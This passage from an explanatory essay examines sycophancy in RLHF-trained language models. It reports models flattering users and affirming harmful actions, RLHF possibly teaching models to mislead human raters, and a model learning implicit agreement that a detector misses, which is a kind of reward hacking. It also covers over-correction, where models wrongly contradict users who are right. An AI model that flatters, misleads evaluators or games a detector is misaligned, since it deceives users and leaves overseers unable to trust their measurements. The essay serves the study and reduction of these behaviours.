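The experimental evidence is weaker than the theory. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025) gave people 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether answers to reading questions and programming tasks were correct, and reported that RLHF had made the models more convincing but no better at the tasks. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts) later found major bugs in the training set-up and, after correcting them for one of the experiments, found no support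 for the original result. It doesn't dispute that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Choices don't separate values from mistakes

Even if a developer knew exactly how raters would choose in every case, the choices wouldn't show what the raters want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of two hidden things: what a person values, and a "planner" that turns those values into choices, with all the person's biases and false beliefs built in. Many different combinations produce the same choices. Here are three that would explain why 60 of 100 raters chose answer A:

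| What the 60 raters value | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Truth | They wrongly believe that antibiotics cure flu |
| Comfort | They know the facts and pick the more comforting answer |
| Truth | They know the facts and reliably pick the opposite of what they want |

If the first explanation is right, the developer should correct the label. If the second is right, the label records a real preference, though perhaps not one that a medical assistant should satisfy. The third is absurd, but the votes don't rule it out, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that any behaviour is consistent with any set of values if the process that turns values into actions is strange enough.

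Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this sort of problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do. Reversing both the values and the planner gives an explanation about as simple as the original. One of the simplest explanations is that people want exactly what they choose and never make mistakes. The Bradley-Terry model comes close to this, since it treats mistakes as random noise around real preferences. When most raters share a mistake, the model records it as something they value.

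Collecting more votes can't help, because the proof already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. Information from outside the votes can help, and Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people value or how they go wrong that observation alone can't supply. They point out that people must already share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

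The result rules out proving from choices alone that a dataset reflects what people value, but a developer with sensible assumptions may still get very close. The developer can reasonably assume that someone with flu wants to get better, and can ask raters what they believe as well as which answer they prefer. The rating form does this by having raters mark the user's claim true or false before they read the answers. The developer still has to assume that raters write down what they really think.

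### People like being affirmed

The evidence that errors tend to favour agreement comes mainly from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026), which studied affirmation of a person's actions rather than agreement with facts. In three experiments, 2,405 participants in the United States received answers that either took their side in a conflict or told them they were in the wrong.

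In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a Reddit poster's dilemma, where the forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chat model over eight turns. The table shows how far affirmation shifted their ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Quality of the answer | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
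|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, tone varied | 804 | +0.64 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dilemma, told that a human or an AI wrote the answer | 801 | +0.90 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

People who received affirming answers also trusted the source more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions.

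In the first experiment, half of the answers had a warm, human-like style and half a neutral, machine-like one. Style made no detectable difference to how much affirmation changed people's judgement of themselves. Telling raters to ignore tone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem, because people respond to the verdict itself. Affirmation can also sound impartial. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. The model told him that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship.

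These participants were closer to users than to trained raters, and nobody asked them to put truth first. However, those in the first two experiments imagined being the person who needed advice, much as HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were asked to do. They preferred affirming answers at least as strongly as the people who discussed their own conflicts, so raters who imagine being the user may not be much more detached than real users.

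The comparison also lacked a neutral condition, partly because people often read neutral answers as approval. For the live chats, the team chose conflicts in which either side could have a point, and told the critical model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have rated the critical model lower because it blamed them unfairly. The experiments show that people prefer affirmation to condemnation, but they don't show whether people prefer flattery to a fair answer.

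People generally like to be affirmed, which can push raters to favor affirming responses. Raters can set this preference aside, which is the best reason to doubt that it must end up in the data. Community Alignment raters apparently did so on some claims about the user, where one might expect flattery to be most tempting. The instructions and the choice of raters affect how much the preference biases the labels.

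### What the 49% figure means

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 chat models and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, meaning 49 percentage points. The preprint of the same title, by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), gives the underlying counts for 3,027 requests for advice. The human answers, mostly popular Reddit comments, affirmed the user 39% of the time. The models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%, which is 48 points higher and more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models' average at only 58%.

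The figure of 49 appears to be an average over three sets of prompts. On requests for advice, the models affirmed the user at a rate 48 percentage points above the human rate. In the Reddit conflicts, they said the user was not at fault 51% of the time. The team had selected these conflicts because the community had blamed the poster, so the human rate was zero. On descriptions of harmful or dishonest actions, the models affirmed the user 47% of the time, but there were no human answers for comparison.

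These rates leave out most of the answers. The team counted only those that clearly affirmed or criticised what the user had done, and dropped the neutral and implicit ones. On the requests for advice, that removed 68% of the human answers and between 57% and 86% of each model's. If we count every answer, humans explicitly affirmed the user in about 12% and the models in about 25%. The difference in criticism was greater, with humans explicitly criticising the user in 19% and the models in only 3%.

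### Claims without a checkable truth

A reference answer can settle whether antibiotics cure flu, but not whether a user was right not to invite a sibling to a party or whether eating meat is wrong. Raters told to put truth first have no established answer to check against on questions like these, so they choose the answer they like.

Raters may not have a settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Wording can also change a choice. People respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", although the two mean the same thing. If a rater would have chosen differently on another day or with another wording, it is hard to say what an unbiased label would be.

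Ghafouri and colleagues think some of these ratings still have value. They treat a preference as real if it stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, fits the person's related views and predicts what they do. A developer can test the first two criteria by repeating some items in different words.

Comparing models with people doesn't supply a neutral standard either, because advice columnists, Reddit users and close friends affirm people at different rates. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised questions about the paper's comparison in a letter to *Science*. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, the team agreed that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use the same model as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement in each role.

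Raters can still check parts of a contested claim. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that affirming answers were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view. Two people who labelled 100 answers for each feature agreed about 85% of the time. A developer could therefore replace "Which answer is better?" with the narrower question "Does the answer consider how the other person might see this?", which raters could answer without deciding who was right. Nobody seems to have tried this as a rating instruction, and a model could learn to satisfy it with one perfunctory sentence.

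### Replacing raters with principles and AI judges

If the bias comes from people, a developer could replace the human raters with an AI judge that compares the two answers against written principles, such as "prefer the answer that corrects a false belief affecting what the user does". Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach. In their analysis, a reward model that favours agreement has usually learned raters' preferences correctly, so improving the model wouldn't help, but replacing the preferences might.

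Mistakes in written principles are also easier to fix when an AI judge applies them. If a developer discovers that an instruction rewarded agreement, the AI judge can go through the whole dataset again with a corrected instruction, at a small fraction of what it would cost to have human raters do the same.

But people write the principles, and the judge is usually a chat model trained on human preferences. The experiments with supportive grading criteria showed that a judge told to grade for a harmless-sounding value can end up rewarding agreement. Judges may also share errors, so a panel gives less protection than its size suggests.

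A judge's accuracy depends on the kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues built a grader that matched the verdict of five experts on 92.9% of 99 difficult held-out examples. Because the sample is so small, the margin of error is about 5 points either way.

An AI judge's accuracy is harder to check when affirmation is less obvious. Cheng and colleagues had two trained students sort answers into four groups: critical, openly affirming, implicitly affirming and neutral. The students agreed only 49% of the time, but agreement rose to 84% when only the critical and openly affirming answers were counted. If people can't agree on whether an answer implicitly affirms the user, their labels can't reliably test an AI judge on that question.

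AI judges are most useful where a developer can give them a reference answer. One simple test is to show a judge the same pair of answers after two prompts, one in which the user says that antibiotics cure flu and one in which the user says they don't. The judge should choose the factually correct answer both times, and if its choice changes, the user's claim is influencing it.

### Penalising agreement during training

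Shapira and colleagues propose keeping the human ratings and correcting the scores during training:

corrected score = score − λ × (1 if the answer endorses a false belief in the prompt, otherwise 0)

Here λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. In the flu example, every agreeing answer scores 0.41 above every correcting one, so a λ of 0.41 makes their scores equal. If the model agreed with the user 30% of the time before training, it will still do so afterwards. A larger λ would reduce that share, but would also move the model further from what raters preferred.

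When scores vary within each group, the right λ also depends on how strongly training favors high scores. In the earlier example, correcting answers all score 1, most agreeing answers score 0, and 5% of agreeing answers are unusually persuasive and score 3. With β at 1, no penalty is necessary because training already reduces agreement. With β at 3, λ has to be about 1.0. A penalty set in a short trial run could therefore be much too small if the developer then trains harder.

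Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with this penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a similar penalty made best-of-N selection less sycophantic.

The penalty's effect depends on how well the detector identifies answers that endorse the false belief. Suppose it catches 80% of agreeing answers in the flu example and misses the 20% that agree only by implication. With λ at 0.41 and β at 5, training raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to about 50%, compared with 77% without a penalty. But the detector now misses about two thirds of the agreeing answers, up from a fifth. The model has learned to agree by implication more often, yet agreement measured with the same detector would appear to have fallen.

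### Contradicting users who are right

The penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, so the developer also needs to identify false beliefs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 prompts contain a false belief. A classifier that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 90 prompts in which the user is wrong and 45 in which the user is right. In a third of the flagged prompts, the model would lose points for agreeing with something true.

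The effect can be large. Suppose the model agrees with a correct user 90% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 70% of the time, which gives that answer a lead of 0.85 points. If the developer mistakenly applies a 2-point penalty, agreement falls to 74% with β at 1 and to 22% with β at 3. With β at 3, the model would usually disagree with a user who correctly says that antibiotics don't work on flu.

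Instructions that reward corrections can cause the same problem. Human ratings offer some protection because people dislike being wrongly contradicted, as the Arena votes showed. A developer who replaces human ratings with a strict judge or a penalty loses that protection.

Common measures of sycophancy don't detect over-correction. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call it "inappropriate pushback", and their headline rate of inappropriate agreement leaves it out. In the Reddit test by Cheng and colleagues, the community had judged every poster to be in the wrong, so a model that condemned everybody would have got a perfect score. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* (2026), Gemini cleared the poster in 18% of these conflicts and Qwen in 79%. Gemini may have judged the conflicts better, or it may have been harsher. Testing both models on posters the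 community had cleared would show which.

Over-correction can also do harm. The critical model in the live chats was told to find fault with whatever the user had done, and its users became less sure that they were right, even though the conflicts were ambiguous. The team describes the difference in confidence as the effect of affirmation, but unfair criticism could explain part of it. Milder corrections may also have drawbacks. Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes Meng's warning that reducing sycophancy could make a model seem less empathetic and less usable.

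### Accepting a small bias and monitoring the model

A developer can also measure what the trained model does instead of trying to prove that the data is free of bias. This is often cheaper. Telling a 51% win rate from an even one takes 19,600 judgements, which would cost $19,600 at a dollar each. Detecting a rise in the model's rate of false agreement from 5% to 6% takes about 8,200 answers each from the old and new models. At less than a cent per answer for an AI grader, grading them all would cost under $165.

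False alarms from the grader inflate the measured rate. The Meta grader wrongly flagged 24 of 168 acceptable answers, or about 14%. At that false-alarm rate, a real rise from 5% to 6% would look like a rise from 18.6% to 19.4%, and detecting it would take about 33,000 answers from each model. Grading them would still cost under $700. The comparison also assumes that the grader makes false alarms equally often for both models, so people should check a sample from each.

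Monitoring finds only the problems developers test for, as OpenAI learned from the GPT-4o update. A useful set of test prompts would include false claims, true claims, contested disputes presented from both sides, and mistakes the user implies but doesn't state. Developers should keep these prompts out of training, because a model that has learned to correct the test examples may still agree with mistakes it hasn't seen.

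How much bias is acceptable depends on what the model is for. Agreeing with one in twenty false claims might be tolerable in a model that helps people write birthday toasts, but not in one that answers questions about medicines. The developer should set separate limits for wrongful agreement and wrongful contradiction before seeing the results. Otherwise, the developer may be tempted to excuse a bad result because approval figures are good.
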